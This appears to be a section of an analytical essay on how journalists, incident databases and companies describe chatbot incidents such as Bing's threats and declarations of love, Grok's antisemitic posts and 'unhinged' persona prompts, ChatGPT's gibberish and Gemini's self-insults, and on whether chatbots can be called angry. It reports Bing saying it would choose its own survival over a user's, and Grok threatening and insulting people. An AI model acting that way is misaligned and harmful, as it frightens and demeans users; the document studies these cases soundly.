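The Bing coverage shows that an incident's classification also depends on how editors divide press reports among incidents. The Washington Post's "Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails", which opens with Marvin von Hagen, appears in two AI Incident Database records: *Incident 503*, on Bing's threats, and another on Bing's persona. The persona record also includes Roose's column and Vice's denial that Bing is sentient, while the threats record includes "Skynet, anyone?" and "Microsoft's new AI BingBot berates users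 and lies". Since the tool codes each incident from all of its reports together, the same article could contribute to two different codes.

### Wording and the choice of similar cases

The database also suggests similar incidents, some chosen by editors and some by software that compares texts. For the Grok record, the editors chose an episode from May 2025, when Grok reportedly inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on other subjects. The software's three suggestions were less consistently relevant. One was a close match: Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that allegedly posted racist and antisemitic messages on Twitter in 2016. Another was a 2015 case that also involved racism, but the system was image-labeling software that labeled Black people as gorillas. The third was about small changes to false claims that let them evade Facebook's fact checks, which has little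 to do with a chatbot praising Hitler. The site invites users to flag unrelated suggestions.

An editor's choice of words can therefore affect which cases a researcher sees side by side. The Bing record has "Hallucinated" in its title, so it will probably seem more similar to cases of invented legal citations than it would if the title were about declarations of love. Atherton and McGregor caution that even an editor's link between two incidents does not prove that they had the same cause.

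### How the OECD's monitor labels articles

Language models do nearly all of the classification at the OECD's monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them by event. A small model filters out events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest from a summary. The models then label each article separately, using its text, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.

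An incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The software labels some articles on the site "complementary information" because they cover background or public reactions that do not amount to a new incident or hazard.

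Another model writes the event's title and summary from three articles, chosen by how highly their outlets rank in their countries. Software also compares the new summary with those already in the monitor. It converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the ten closest to the new one, and uses a language model to judge whether any of them belong with it. Wording can therefore affect how events are grouped at this step too.

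An event takes the label given to most of its articles, so the wording of one article matters most when there are few others. If an event has three articles and one changes from hazard to incident, the event's label may change too. The label of a major scandal with a hundred articles would be unlikely to change.

### The Grok entry of July 2025

The OECD's *Grok AI Update Causes Offensive and Harmful Outputs on X Platform* covers well over a hundred articles, mostly Polish and Turkish, about Grok's insults to politicians and other public figures. The first are dated July 8, 2025. Several headlines include the claim that Grok had gone mad, but neither the entry's machine-written title nor its summary repeats it. The summary does use the character word "aggressive", but only to describe Grok's responses.

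The software gave each article a label and a reason. The table shows ten of these articles. The last three are about a statement by Turkish minister Abdulkadir Uraloğlu on whether the government would block Grok.

| Date | Headline or part of it, with outlet | Label | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 8 | "Grok oszalał?" (Has Grok gone mad?), Niezalezna.pl | Complementary information | Public surprise, with no documented harm |
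| July 8 | "AI Elona Muska w amoku" (Elon Musk's AI runs amok), Cyfrowa | Incident | Insults to individuals and communities |
| July 8 | "Co się dzieje z Grokiem?" (What is happening with Grok?), Gazeta.pl | Hazard | Harm plausible but not reported |
| July 9 | "Sztuczna inteligencja od Elona Muska oszalała" (Elon Musk's AI has gone mad), Dziennik | Incident | Vulgar insults and hate speech |
| July 9 | "Dlaczego Grok 'wpadł w szał'?" (Why did Grok "fly into a rage"?), TOK FM | Incident | Damage to reputations |
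| July 9 | "Grok neden çıldırdı" (Why did Grok go mad), ODATV | Incident | Antisemitic stereotypes and false political claims |
| July 10 | "Grok mu çıldırdı yoksa musk mı" (Did Grok go mad, or did Musk), Hürriyet | Incident | Insults, threats and racist remarks |
| July 9 | "Erişim engeli yok" (There is no access ban), En Son Haber | Hazard | No actual harm reported |
| July 9 | "Grok'a erişim engeli var mı?" (Is there an access ban on Grok?), Yeni Çağ | Complementary information | Focus on the official response |
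| July 9 | "Gerekirse yasaklarız" (We will ban it if necessary), Sabah | Incident | Offensive content aimed at individuals |

Calling a chatbot mad does not seem to make the software classify an event as more serious. The software gave "Grok oszalał?" ("Has Grok gone mad?") the weaker label of background, but it labeled as incidents the articles under at least seven other headlines in the entry that describe Grok as going mad, flying into a rage or running amok.

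Labels varied just as much when the headlines were neutral. Eight headlines mention Uraloğlu's statement, and none uses a character word for Grok. The software labeled six of the articles incidents, one a hazard and one complementary information. The labels differed over what counts as harm. In its stated reason for En Son Haber's article, the software treats the government's moves as precautions against possible harm. For the article in Dünya, another newspaper, it takes the prosecutors' investigation and more than 50 requests to remove content as signs that harm had already happened.

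The headlines cannot show what caused the labels, because the articles differ in much more than their choice of words. One may quote the insults at length while another mentions them in passing. The articles also differ in date. The software labeled two of the nine articles from July 8 as something other than incidents, but only three of the far larger number of Grok articles from the following days. By then prosecutors in Ankara had opened an investigation and a Polish minister had talked of shutting down X, so reporters had official reactions to write about. The software often treats such reactions as confirmation of harm, although an investigation shows only that officials suspect it. It did so again with a later Grok episode, in the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts*.

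A second entry, the OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'*, comes closer to a controlled comparison because five of its articles share the headline "'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'". The software labeled four of them incidents, including those from TechCrunch and Yahoo. It labeled the fifth, on Ben Werdmüller's blog, complementary information because it was mainly about who controls AI models. A NewsBytes article had a character word in its headline, "Does Musk's Grok chatbot hate Democrats?", and the software labeled it a hazard. The stated reason was again the lack of a specific harm.

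Character words may still affect the classification. The software's stated reasons are text from a language model and, like a chatbot's explanation of its own behavior, may not reveal what produced the label. A word like "mad" could lead the software to treat the insults in an article as more serious, even if its stated reason mentions only the insults.

The reason given for a whole event needs particular care, because in both Grok entries it is identical to the reason for one of the articles. The entry on Grok's "improvements" consists largely of articles from July 6 and 7, but the reason for the whole event includes "calls for violence reminiscent of the Holocaust", a phrase from the label on an Israel Hayom article of July 9.

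### How far do coders agree?

A small effect of wording would be hard to detect if coders often disagreed about the same text. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, two annotators from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, classify each incident independently, and others then review their work. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it. They found intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly, especially difficult to code. Stories about angry or lovesick chatbots mostly involve this kind of harm, and often the only evidence is a transcript and the user's account of the conversation.

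MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each classified the same ten incidents from the database. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement on the risk levels defined in the EU's AI Act was higher, at 0.56. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on one set of answers, which MIT used to test eight language models.

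All eight models agreed with the shared answers on the causal fields more often than the two reviewers had agreed with each other. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight initially did worse than chance, and the team then clarified the instructions. With the clarifications, Claude Opus 4.6 at least matched the human level of agreement on all five sets of codes. The wording of the instructions evidently matters a great deal, which is also the theme of *Advancing AI Incidents Classification*, by Chen, Do and colleagues. But the sample was only ten incidents, and the team developed its clarifications on those same incidents.

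Agreement with human reviewers also can't show whether character words affect a classification. The MIT reviewers had to rely only on the raw reports, so if a story about a raging chatbot misled them and the model in the same way, they would still agree. Mylius found in spot checks that about 20 percent of incidents may have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, with more variation in categories that "depend more on the semantics of the reports". That extra variation could arise because wording affects the ratings or because those categories are vaguer.

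### A rewording test

A more direct test would change only the character words. Researchers could take a few hundred articles about chatbot incidents and write a second version of each, replacing the reporter's character words with a description of what the chatbot output, how often and under what conditions. For example, "Grok went berserk" might become "Grok posted insults in reply to several users". The researchers would then classify both versions with the same model and instructions, and count how many labels changed.

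When editing the articles, the researchers should keep quotations from the chatbot, because "I'm in love with you" is part of what happened. They should also keep reports that users were frightened, which may be evidence of harm. Verbs like "threatened" describe both an act and an attitude, so the researchers should decide how to treat them before seeing any results. A third version, with the same number of changes to unrelated words, would show how much difference editing makes in general. Adding "unhinged" to plain articles would be a useful reverse test.

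Some labels would change even without editing. MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents. The most consistent, Claude Opus 4.6, repeated its classifications 94 percent of the time on average, while the least consistent, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so 69 percent of the time. A researcher who reran 100 unedited articles might therefore see about 6 labels change with Opus and about 31 with Haiku. If ten labels changed after the researcher removed the character words, that would be weak evidence of an effect with Opus and no evidence with Haiku.

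The direction of the changes would be more informative than their number, because random variation should produce changes in both directions. If character words matter, removing them might shift the Entity code from AI toward human, or the OECD's label from incident toward hazard. The Timing field, which records whether the problem arose before or after a system came into use, could serve as a check because calling the system angry should not affect it.

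If rewording an article systematically changed how the software classified incidents, the change would be an error for some codes but not others. The OECD defines an incident by actual harm, which rewording an article cannot change, so a systematic shift in those labels would be an error. Entity and Intent are defined by how a risk "is presented", so software that changed those codes when the presentation changed would be following its instructions. In that case, it would be a mistake to cite the 699 incidents with AI as the entity as a count of incidents that AI systems had caused.

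## Do incidents described in the same words have the same cause?

News stories and incident codes are weak evidence of what made a chatbot produce strange text. The companies that run the chatbots have better evidence, because they can see the code, the hidden instructions and the logs. But most companies would rather blame a bug, which they can fix, than a flaw in their model or a decision by their managers. Their explanations of the four episodes from 2023 to 2025 vary widely in detail, and some are easier for outsiders to check than others.

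### What the companies said

OpenAI's explanation of ChatGPT's gibberish is the most specific about a mechanism. In an incident report published about a day after its first public notice, OpenAI wrote that an "optimization to the user experience" had introduced a bug into the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The "inference kernels", small programs that each do one part of the arithmetic, gave wrong results on certain configurations of GPUs, the chips that run the model. The model therefore chose slightly wrong numbers, and the words they stood for made no sense together.

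This fits what users saw, since the gibberish appeared unprovoked in conversations on unrelated subjects and stopped within hours after OpenAI announced that it had found the problem. OpenAI did not name the optimization or explain why testing had missed the bug, so outsiders cannot check the details. But little in the report makes the company look good, which is some reason to believe it.

xAI gave a longer account of Grok's antisemitic posts, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, an update to code upstream of Grok's account brought back a set of discarded instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. That would put the end at about 6 p.m. Eastern time on July 8, which matches Czopek's timeline of when Grok's account disowned the posts.

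Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of how it found the cause. The company ran "multiple ablations", experiments that remove part of a system to see what changes, and traced the posts to three lines of instructions: that Grok was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and that it should reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

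An ablation is the right kind of experiment for this question, but the passage contains no ablation results. Engadget also notes that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. The account's emphasis on what other users had posted doesn't easily explain those references, but the line about giving offense might.

Shortly before xAI's statement, the computer scientists Foulds, Feldman and Pan (2025) suspected a different cause. In *Grok's MechaHitler Antisemitic Rant shows how Generative AI can be Weaponized*, they pointed to a July 4 update that told Grok to "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that media viewpoints were biased. They observed that neither instruction explicitly called for hate speech. They also mentioned Elon Musk's plan to have Grok rewrite its own training data to match his beliefs, and thought something like this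 could explain the posts.

xAI's statement contradicts that suggestion. Wccftech quotes the company as writing that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This is the part of the account that serves xAI best, since the model is its main product, and even xAI's own findings support it only partly. If the posts stopped when engineers removed the three lines, the lines were part of the cause. But none of them mentions Hitler, and a model with different training might have followed them without praising him. Researchers could find out how much the model contributed by giving the same lines and the same posts to several companies' models.

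On the evening of February 15, 2023, hours before Kevin Roose's column appeared, Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing. The post concedes that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft attributed this to long sessions, which could "confuse the model on what questions it is answering", and to the model at times reflecting users' tone. The Register's *Microsoft's new AI BingBot berates users and lies* (2023) recast this as confirmation that Bing would "go off the rails".

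Some of Roose's conversation fits this explanation, since it was long and the declaration of love followed friendly messages from him. The next hour fits less well, because a model that mirrored its user's tone should have dropped the subject when he did. The quarrel over *Avatar: The Way of Water* fits even less well. Bing had already confused the dates in its first answer, so a long session cannot have caused the error.

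Microsoft soon limited sessions to five turns, where a turn is one question and one reply, and began clearing the context after each session. In its announcement, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, it presented this as a remedy for confusion in long chats. The limit was a sensible precaution but a poor test of that explanation, because users need several turns to provoke a chatbot, confuse it or draw it into almost any other odd exchange. A limit would probably have reduced strange conversations whatever had caused them.

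Microsoft also made the problem sound specific to unusual users. It wrote in its first post that the mirroring took so much prompting that "most of you won't run into it", and said in the announcement that about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", as Fortune (2023) reported. But a Microsoft employee could have done what Roose did in one evening, even though thousands of users will try things that a small team won't think of.

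Google's explanation of Gemini's self-insults is by far the least detailed. Logan Kilpatrick's post consisted of one sentence about an "annoying infinite looping bug" and a joke. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* (2025) notes that Google gave no further details, and PC Gamer (2025) that Kilpatrick had not followed up. According to Windows Central, a Google DeepMind spokesperson did tell Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1 percent of Gemini's traffic and that the company had already shipped updates. Gemini is so widely used that slightly under 1 percent could still be a very large number of conversations.

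"Looping bug" is also closer to a description than to a cause. It describes the repetition, which was already obvious from 86 copies of "I am a disgrace", but does not explain why the repeated phrase was an insult, or why the comments grew darker over more than twenty attempts before the repetition began. Programmers have posted plenty of despairing text online, so the model may have been continuing its own log of failures in the voice of a despairing programmer. If so, the cause would lie in its training and context, and "bug" would be a loose name for it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* sensibly uses the more cautious wording "Attributed to Bug" in its title.

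### The same words for different causes

If the companies' explanations are roughly right, ChatGPT's gibberish came from faulty arithmetic, Grok's posts from changed instructions and Bing's outbursts partly from drift over long conversations. Journalists used the same phrases for all three. Digital Trends called ChatGPT's nonsense "unhinged", a word testers had already used for Bing, and Futurism later called Grok "the unhinged algorithm". The table gives one example of each use.

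| Phrase | Bing (long conversations) | ChatGPT (faulty arithmetic) | Grok (changed instructions) | Gemini ("looping bug") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "unhinged" | Pringle | Digital Trends | Futurism | |
| "off the rails" | The Register | The Daily Beast | Engadget | |
| "meltdown" | | Griffin | Futurism | NDTV |

Words for madness also appeared across different chatbots and languages, from users' posts about ChatGPT to the Polish and Turkish headlines about Grok. Someone who had read only these phrases might reasonably have thought that chatbots were prone to a single disorder.

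That mistake could have had practical consequences. Microsoft's explanation suggests that starting a new conversation would help a Bing user whose conversation had turned strange. A ChatGPT user who did the same in February 2024 might have got more gibberish, because the fault was in OpenAI's servers rather than in the conversation. Starting a new conversation would not have helped someone whom Grok had insulted in public.

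### Different words for the same cause

Incidents described in different words can also have the same cause. Reporters described Bing as in love with one user and hostile to others, but Microsoft gave the same two reasons for all its unwelcome replies. The descriptions differ because the content of the conversations differed, which does not imply two separate faults.

xAI also blamed changed instructions for Grok's "white genocide" replies of May 2025, which had answered posts about baseball, Medicaid and the new pope. The company said that somebody had modified the instructions without authorization. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* found the company "short on details". It also warned against relying on the supposed text of the change, which Grok itself had supplied to the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci.

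Better evidence came from outside the company. Independent researchers prefixed ordinary questions with an instruction to treat the genocide claims as true and got similar responses, according to Foulds and colleagues. The experiment cannot establish that someone at xAI added such an instruction, but it shows that adding one is enough to produce the behavior. There is no comparable evidence for the companies' accounts of Bing or Gemini.

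Changed instructions probably caused both Grok episodes, but people described them differently. Futurism recalled that Grok had gone on "bizarre rants" in May. In July, the same site described a "full-on Nazi tailspin", Axios described a "Nazi bender", and Musk said the chatbot was "too eager to please". "Bizarre rants" suggests an obsessive who talks about one subject to everyone, which is nearly the opposite of a person who tries too hard to please.

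Character words can also hide what incidents have in common. The phrases "in love" for Bing and "Nazi bender" for Grok give no hint that both companies thought matching the tone of the input had contributed. Microsoft wrote that its model at times reflected the user's tone, and one of the three lines xAI blamed was an instruction to reflect the tone of a post. Microsoft described this as something the model tended to do, whereas xAI had written it into Grok's instructions.

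### "Unhinged" as a product mode

"Unhinged" has also been the name of a Grok feature. TechCrunch's *Grok may soon get an 'Unhinged Mode'* (2025) reported in January that xAI's website described the coming mode's responses as "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive". By May, xAI (2025) had reworded the page to say that users "could instruct Grok to be 'unhinged'", with sometimes offensive results, and had added, "You direct the interaction with Grok." xAI had gone from presenting the offense as its own intention to presenting it as the result of a user's choice.

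Grok's voice mode would scream at users who wanted it to, according to TechRadar's *Grok 3's voice mode is unhinged, and that's the point*. In August 2025, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions behind several characters. One described the model as "a crazy conspiracist" and said that most people would call it a lunatic. Another, for a comedian, included an instruction to be "unhinged and crazy", written in capital letters with an expletive, as MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More* reports. In these cases the character word was part of the cause, because xAI had written it into the prompt.

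A screamed insult from Grok can therefore be a malfunction or an intended feature, depending on the settings. A short clip on social media may not show which it was, and a headline about "unhinged Grok" could refer to either. OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025), which was labeled by software, classifies the exposure of the prompts as an incident but also mentions "intentional design choices", so an entry in the monitor does not imply a malfunction.

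By 2026 SpaceX was responsible for Grok and preparing to sell shares to the public. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the company's filing, in which SpaceX warns investors that features such as "'Spicy' Imagine Mode and 'Unhinged' Voice Mode" could bring lawsuits, regulatory action and damage to its reputation. Gizmodo's *'MechaHitler' Is SpaceX's Problem Now* describes the voice mode as "a combative personality setting".

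The mode's name seems to have misled at least one tracker. According to the machine-written summary of OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), Grok produced sexualized images "particularly in 'Spicy' and 'Unhinged' modes". In the filing, however, "Unhinged" is a voice mode and "Spicy" is the image mode. The software appears to have confused the two, and a researcher who relied on the summary would wrongly blame the voice mode for the images.

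### Do "confused" and "too eager to please" explain anything?

The companies' explanations also contain character words. Microsoft described its model as confused, Musk described Grok as too eager to please, and xAI wrote that the three lines had led Grok to "ignore its core values". One way to judge such a phrase is to check what information the explanation loses without it.

Microsoft's word "confuse" is harmless shorthand, because Microsoft attached it to a condition (15 or more questions) and a specific problem (losing track of which question to answer). Without the word, the claim would be that Bing often answers the wrong question in long sessions, which anyone with enough transcripts could test. The word still explains less than it seems to, because a model that lost track of the question should give irrelevant answers, and it is not clear why those would be threats or declarations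 of love.

"Too eager to please" is less well supported. If it were accurate, Grok would have flattered users of any political opinion and would not have praised Hitler to people who had shown no wish for it. Engadget describes some of the posts as unprompted, which counts against the second prediction. Musk's other phrase, "too compliant to user prompts", is better because it describes a relation between input and output that someone could measure. But both phrases draw attention to the users who baited Grok and away from the people who had told it to match the tone of users' posts. xAI's later account was better in this respect because it identified lines of text that the company could remove.

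### Symptom and diagnosis

The press vocabulary can still be useful. Doctors record a fever before they know whether influenza, malaria or an infected wound caused it, because a fever is a sign that something is wrong and helps them judge how urgently to act. A report that a chatbot "turned hostile" can be useful in the same way if readers take it as a description of what a user encountered, not as a diagnosis of a condition in the chatbot.

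People have applied "unhinged" to threats, bad arithmetic and a comedy setting, and no test can settle whether the word fits, as a thermometer can for a fever. Descriptions such as "threatened a user" and "produced unreadable text" are more useful because they distinguish incidents that harm people in different ways.

Grouping incidents by symptom is the right approach for protecting users. A person who receives a threat may need reassurance that the chatbot can't carry it out, whatever produced the text. Common Sense Media (2026), which rates technology for families, found that teenagers could easily reach Grok's behavior-changing modes because the website did not check ages and the app relied on users to report their own. A frightening reply that the company designed is just as frightening to a 13-year-old as one it did not intend. Filters that remove hate speech or threats before anyone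 sees them also work on symptoms, so they can catch outputs whose causes nobody has identified.

How to prevent an incident depends on its cause. Microsoft's five-turn limit would not have helped the ChatGPT user who got gibberish in reply to a simple question about computers, and repairing OpenAI's kernels would not have changed Grok's instructions. Futurism reports that after the May episode xAI promised a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed. Such a team responds to bad answers without removing their cause, and less than two months later another change of instructions went live.

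Editors of the AI Incident Database file a new case as a "variant" of an old one only when the causes, harms and AI system are the same, but the database also lists textually similar cases regardless of cause. For Gemini's self-insults, that list includes a "bot loop" on Wikipedia, in which programs kept undoing each other's edits. The two cases may have only the word "loop" in common.

Whether two incidents count as having the same cause depends on who is trying to prevent them and what that person can change. ChatGPT's faulty kernel and Grok's bad line of instructions have little in common for an engineer, but to a manager who approves releases, both are updates that made a chatbot's output worse and reached the public before anyone noticed. Running a few hundred ordinary questions through each new version might have caught both, if the test for ChatGPT used the affected chips and the test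 for Grok included some hateful threads.

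## Can a chatbot be called angry without claiming that it feels anything?

If "turned hostile" can describe a symptom, perhaps "angry" can too. Someone who writes "Bing became angry" about the quarrel over *Avatar: The Way of Water* may mean only that the replies grew accusing and seemed likely to stay that way. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for more than fifty years about whether people may use mental words for machines in this sense. Some object to the word "angry", and others think "Bing" is the wrong subject. Research on chimpanzees from the 1940s suggests that "became" also needs more evidence than it usually gets.

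### Is the word false or only premature?

Drew McDermott's 1976 warning about "wishful mnemonics" left room for mental terms that prove justified. In the passage that Bender and Inie quote, a programmer who names code after a mental ability is at fault only until "proven innocent". If he starts with a neutral label, he can then try to show that the mental term fits.

A writer could treat Bing the same way, first giving a neutral label, say H7, to a run of replies that accuse the user, resist correction and demand an apology. The writer would then show that H7 works in some respects as anger does in people, for instance by fading after an apology. Until someone does this, "Bing became angry" is premature, but it could turn out to be acceptable.

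Bender and Inie use McDermott's warning to support a stronger view. They hold that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence would not make a system intelligent, so it could not justify the word. They also object to words for mental failures, arguing that saying a system "ignored" something implies that it could have paid attention. By the same reasoning, calling Bing calm or patient would be as wrong as calling it angry.

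Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that when a language model seems to reason, it may be outputting likely next words that people interpret as thought. Her history of the field includes ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. One of its rules swapped the pronouns in a user's statement and added a stock phrase, so "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?" A user could easily have thought that reply sounded defensive or hurt, although the rule had nothing to do with hatred.

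ELIZA proves that a process without emotion can produce emotional text, but not that all emotional text from machines comes from such a process. A modern language model is far more complicated than ELIZA's pronoun swapping, and saying that it "outputs likely next words" leaves open what it must compute to find those words. To continue a quarrel convincingly, a model probably has to track which speaker is angry and about what. Tracking anger is not the same as feeling it, but it might be enough for McDermott's purposes.

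### Can prediction justify a mental word?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a mental word could be justified by its usefulness. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess-playing computer's next move. From the physical stance, a person works out what the machine's electrical states will cause. From the design stance, a person assumes that the program works as intended and predicts the move from its instructions. By 1971, the best chess computers were already too complex for either method. Their opponents did better with the intentional stance, treating the computer as having goals and information and asking what move would be most rational.

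Dennett wrote that calling these states beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" made no difference to the prediction. A chess player can use the method without having an opinion about whether the computer is conscious. Dennett added that a player who refuses to use it can expect to lose to the computer.

Dennett's intentional stance seems to allow "Bing became angry" whenever the sentence helps a user predict the next reply. But his paper gives less support for ascribing anger than for ascribing belief. Dennett imagined applying the stance to creatures on another planet, and called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because it assumed only rationality, perception and action, not that the creatures shared human attitudes, hopes or foibles. He mentions hopes and fears among the states that people can ascribe to a system, so he didn't rule out emotion words altogether.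 Still, a chess computer's "desire" to protect its queen follows from the rules of chess, whereas nothing about giving cinema times makes it rational for a chatbot to demand an apology.

Dennett also held that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction. ChatGPT wrote "a mouse of science" in February 2024 because of faulty arithmetic, by OpenAI's account, and no theory about its beliefs or moods would have helped users predict the phrase. Dennett wrote that when people become too unpredictable for the intentional stance, others sometimes abandon it and manage them according to known patterns of response, an attitude he associated with the treatment of the insane. Calling a chatbot "unhinged" may therefore be a sign that the intentional stance has failed, in which case the word does little to help a reader predict the chatbot's behavior.

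A critic could reply that a useful way of talking may still be false. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, addressed this problem with a set of pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. A program printed them by alternating ten black dots with ten white dots, which produced a row of black bars, and then adding varying amounts of random noise. Listing every dot in a picture takes 900 bits, but most of the pictures can be described in fewer bits by stating the rule and then listing the exceptions. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. In the noisiest picture, there are so many exceptions that stating the rule saves nothing.

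He argued that beliefs are real in roughly this way. His position lies between those of philosophers who expect to find beliefs as structures in the brain and philosophers who think beliefs do not exist.

"Bing became angry after the second message" would pass this test if a reader could use it to reconstruct the later replies with few corrections. A few exceptions would not matter much. Love is still the theme of Kevin Roose's conversation, for example, even though an ordinary answer about garden rakes interrupts it.

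Almost any sensible summary is shorter than a complete record, including one that mentions no emotion, such as "Bing kept insisting that the year was 2022 and blamed the user". Dennett accepts that the same data may have several descriptions, some more efficient than others. His test can show that the replies had a pattern, but to justify "angry" a writer would have to show that it works better than other short descriptions.

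### Was it Bing that became angry?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply ordinary mental words to the character a chatbot plays rather than to the chatbot itself. On their account, the hidden instructions introduce the character, and the conversation can then extend or overwrite it. A chatbot with a suitable prompt will play a rejected lover or a rogue AI because its training text contains many love triangles and many stories about machines that attack people to protect themselves. One of their examples is Bing's reply to Marvin von Hagen about choosing its own survival over his. "Bing became angry" would then be a loose way of saying that Bing was playing a character who became angry.

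They add that the comparison with an actor is imperfect, because a chatbot does not choose one role and study it in advance. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks it questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. The chatbot had not settled on one object at the start, so any object that fit its answers was still possible.

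Someone with access to the system could apply the same procedure to the quarrel about *Avatar* by regenerating Bing's reply to the user's objection a hundred times. If 95 of the replies were accusing, "angry" would describe the role at that point quite well. If half were apologetic, the user had met one of several characters that the conversation allowed, and a headline about Bing's temper would be based on which one happened to appear.

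Shanahan and colleagues write mainly about models that have had no post-training, and they say it is unclear how well their account fits models that have, which include commercial chatbots. They also write that there is "no-one at home" in such a system. This may well be true, but it does not follow from the idea of role-play, since human actors have feelings while they play angry characters. A chatbot's threats are also not harmless just because it is playing a part. As Shanahan and colleagues point out, it may do real damage if it can send email or move money.

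In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the character itself may have a mind. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks a persisting companion is an illusion because computers in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might process successive steps of one conversation. Keeling and Street reply that the character is located in the conversation, so it can persist when the hardware changes.

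Most of their argument concerns a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a character called the Ruthless Queen. The other player can predict the game quite well from the Queen's temper, but he can do at least as well by thinking about Roberta, who wants to keep the game going and has beliefs about how the Queen behaves. Thinking about Roberta also works when the players stop to argue about the rules, so there is no need to count the Queen as an extra mind. They think a chatbot's character is different because the language model behind it has no unified psychology of its own, which leaves the character's mental states as the best available basis for prediction.

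They also contrast the character with Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If the man's brother joined him on the island, the two would have no reason to agree about Wilson's moods, because the ball does nothing that could prove either of them wrong. A chatbot replies, so two users who made the same wrong prediction could both revise it.

If this is right, "Bing became angry" could be literally true of the character. The conclusion depends on interpretationism, the theory that a system has mental states if ascribing them is the best way to predict it. Keeling and Street do not try to prove that theory, and they take no position on whether characters are conscious. Their account would therefore allow anger without any feeling, whereas most newspaper readers take the word to imply feeling. They also argue that users would agree about a character, but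 they do not measure whether users do. And they need to show that ascribing anger predicts the chatbot's replies better than a short rule such as "the next reply will match the tone of the last few". Doing better than a physical account of the computer is not enough, because nobody would use one for prediction.

A more cautious option is fictionalism, on which a statement can be worth making even though it is not literally true. The philosopher Peter Smith, whom Dennett quotes, took this view of centers of gravity. A fictionalist about chatbots could say that Sydney was in love in the story, just as Frodo lived at Bag End in the story. Keeling and Street treat chatbot characters as a different kind of thing from characters in novels. One important difference is that Tolkien's text is fixed, so readers can check where Frodo lived, whereas regenerating a chatbot's reply may change the story.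 Readers must also remember the words "in the story", which headlines rarely include.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise accepts "as-if" descriptions but separates them from claims about real capacities. Freire, Nahon and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind behind humanlike text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They treat Dennett's method as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system really is. That reading fits his 1971 paper better than his 1991 paper, in which he argued that the patterns the method reveals are real.

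### Shy, friendly and angry chimpanzees

People who study animals have faced the same choice of words. In *What is an animal emotion?* (2011), the primatologist Frans de Waal observed that their vocabulary is full of emotional terms, such as "alarm calls", although they avoid emotion as an explicit topic.

Researchers at the Yerkes Laboratories, which housed about 30 adolescent and adult chimpanzees, spent two years trying to describe the animals' temperaments without human terms. The psychologist Donald Hebb reported in *Emotion In Man And Animal* (1946) that they obtained "an almost endless series of specific acts" in which nobody could find any order. Human words for emotions and attitudes worked much better. A newcomer who knew that one animal was friendly and another hated people could handle them more safely than with the list of acts.

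The staff used these words quite precisely. "Fear" meant avoidance of a particular object or place. "Nervousness" was a temporary readiness to avoid things a chimpanzee would not normally avoid, while a "shy" chimpanzee avoided strangers but not those it knew. Nobody could recognize shyness in this sense from a single encounter, because the word also describes how the animal behaves in other encounters. Hebb defined emotion as a state of the nervous system, inferred from behavior, that makes certain actions more likely, and he explicitly excluded consciousness from the definition.

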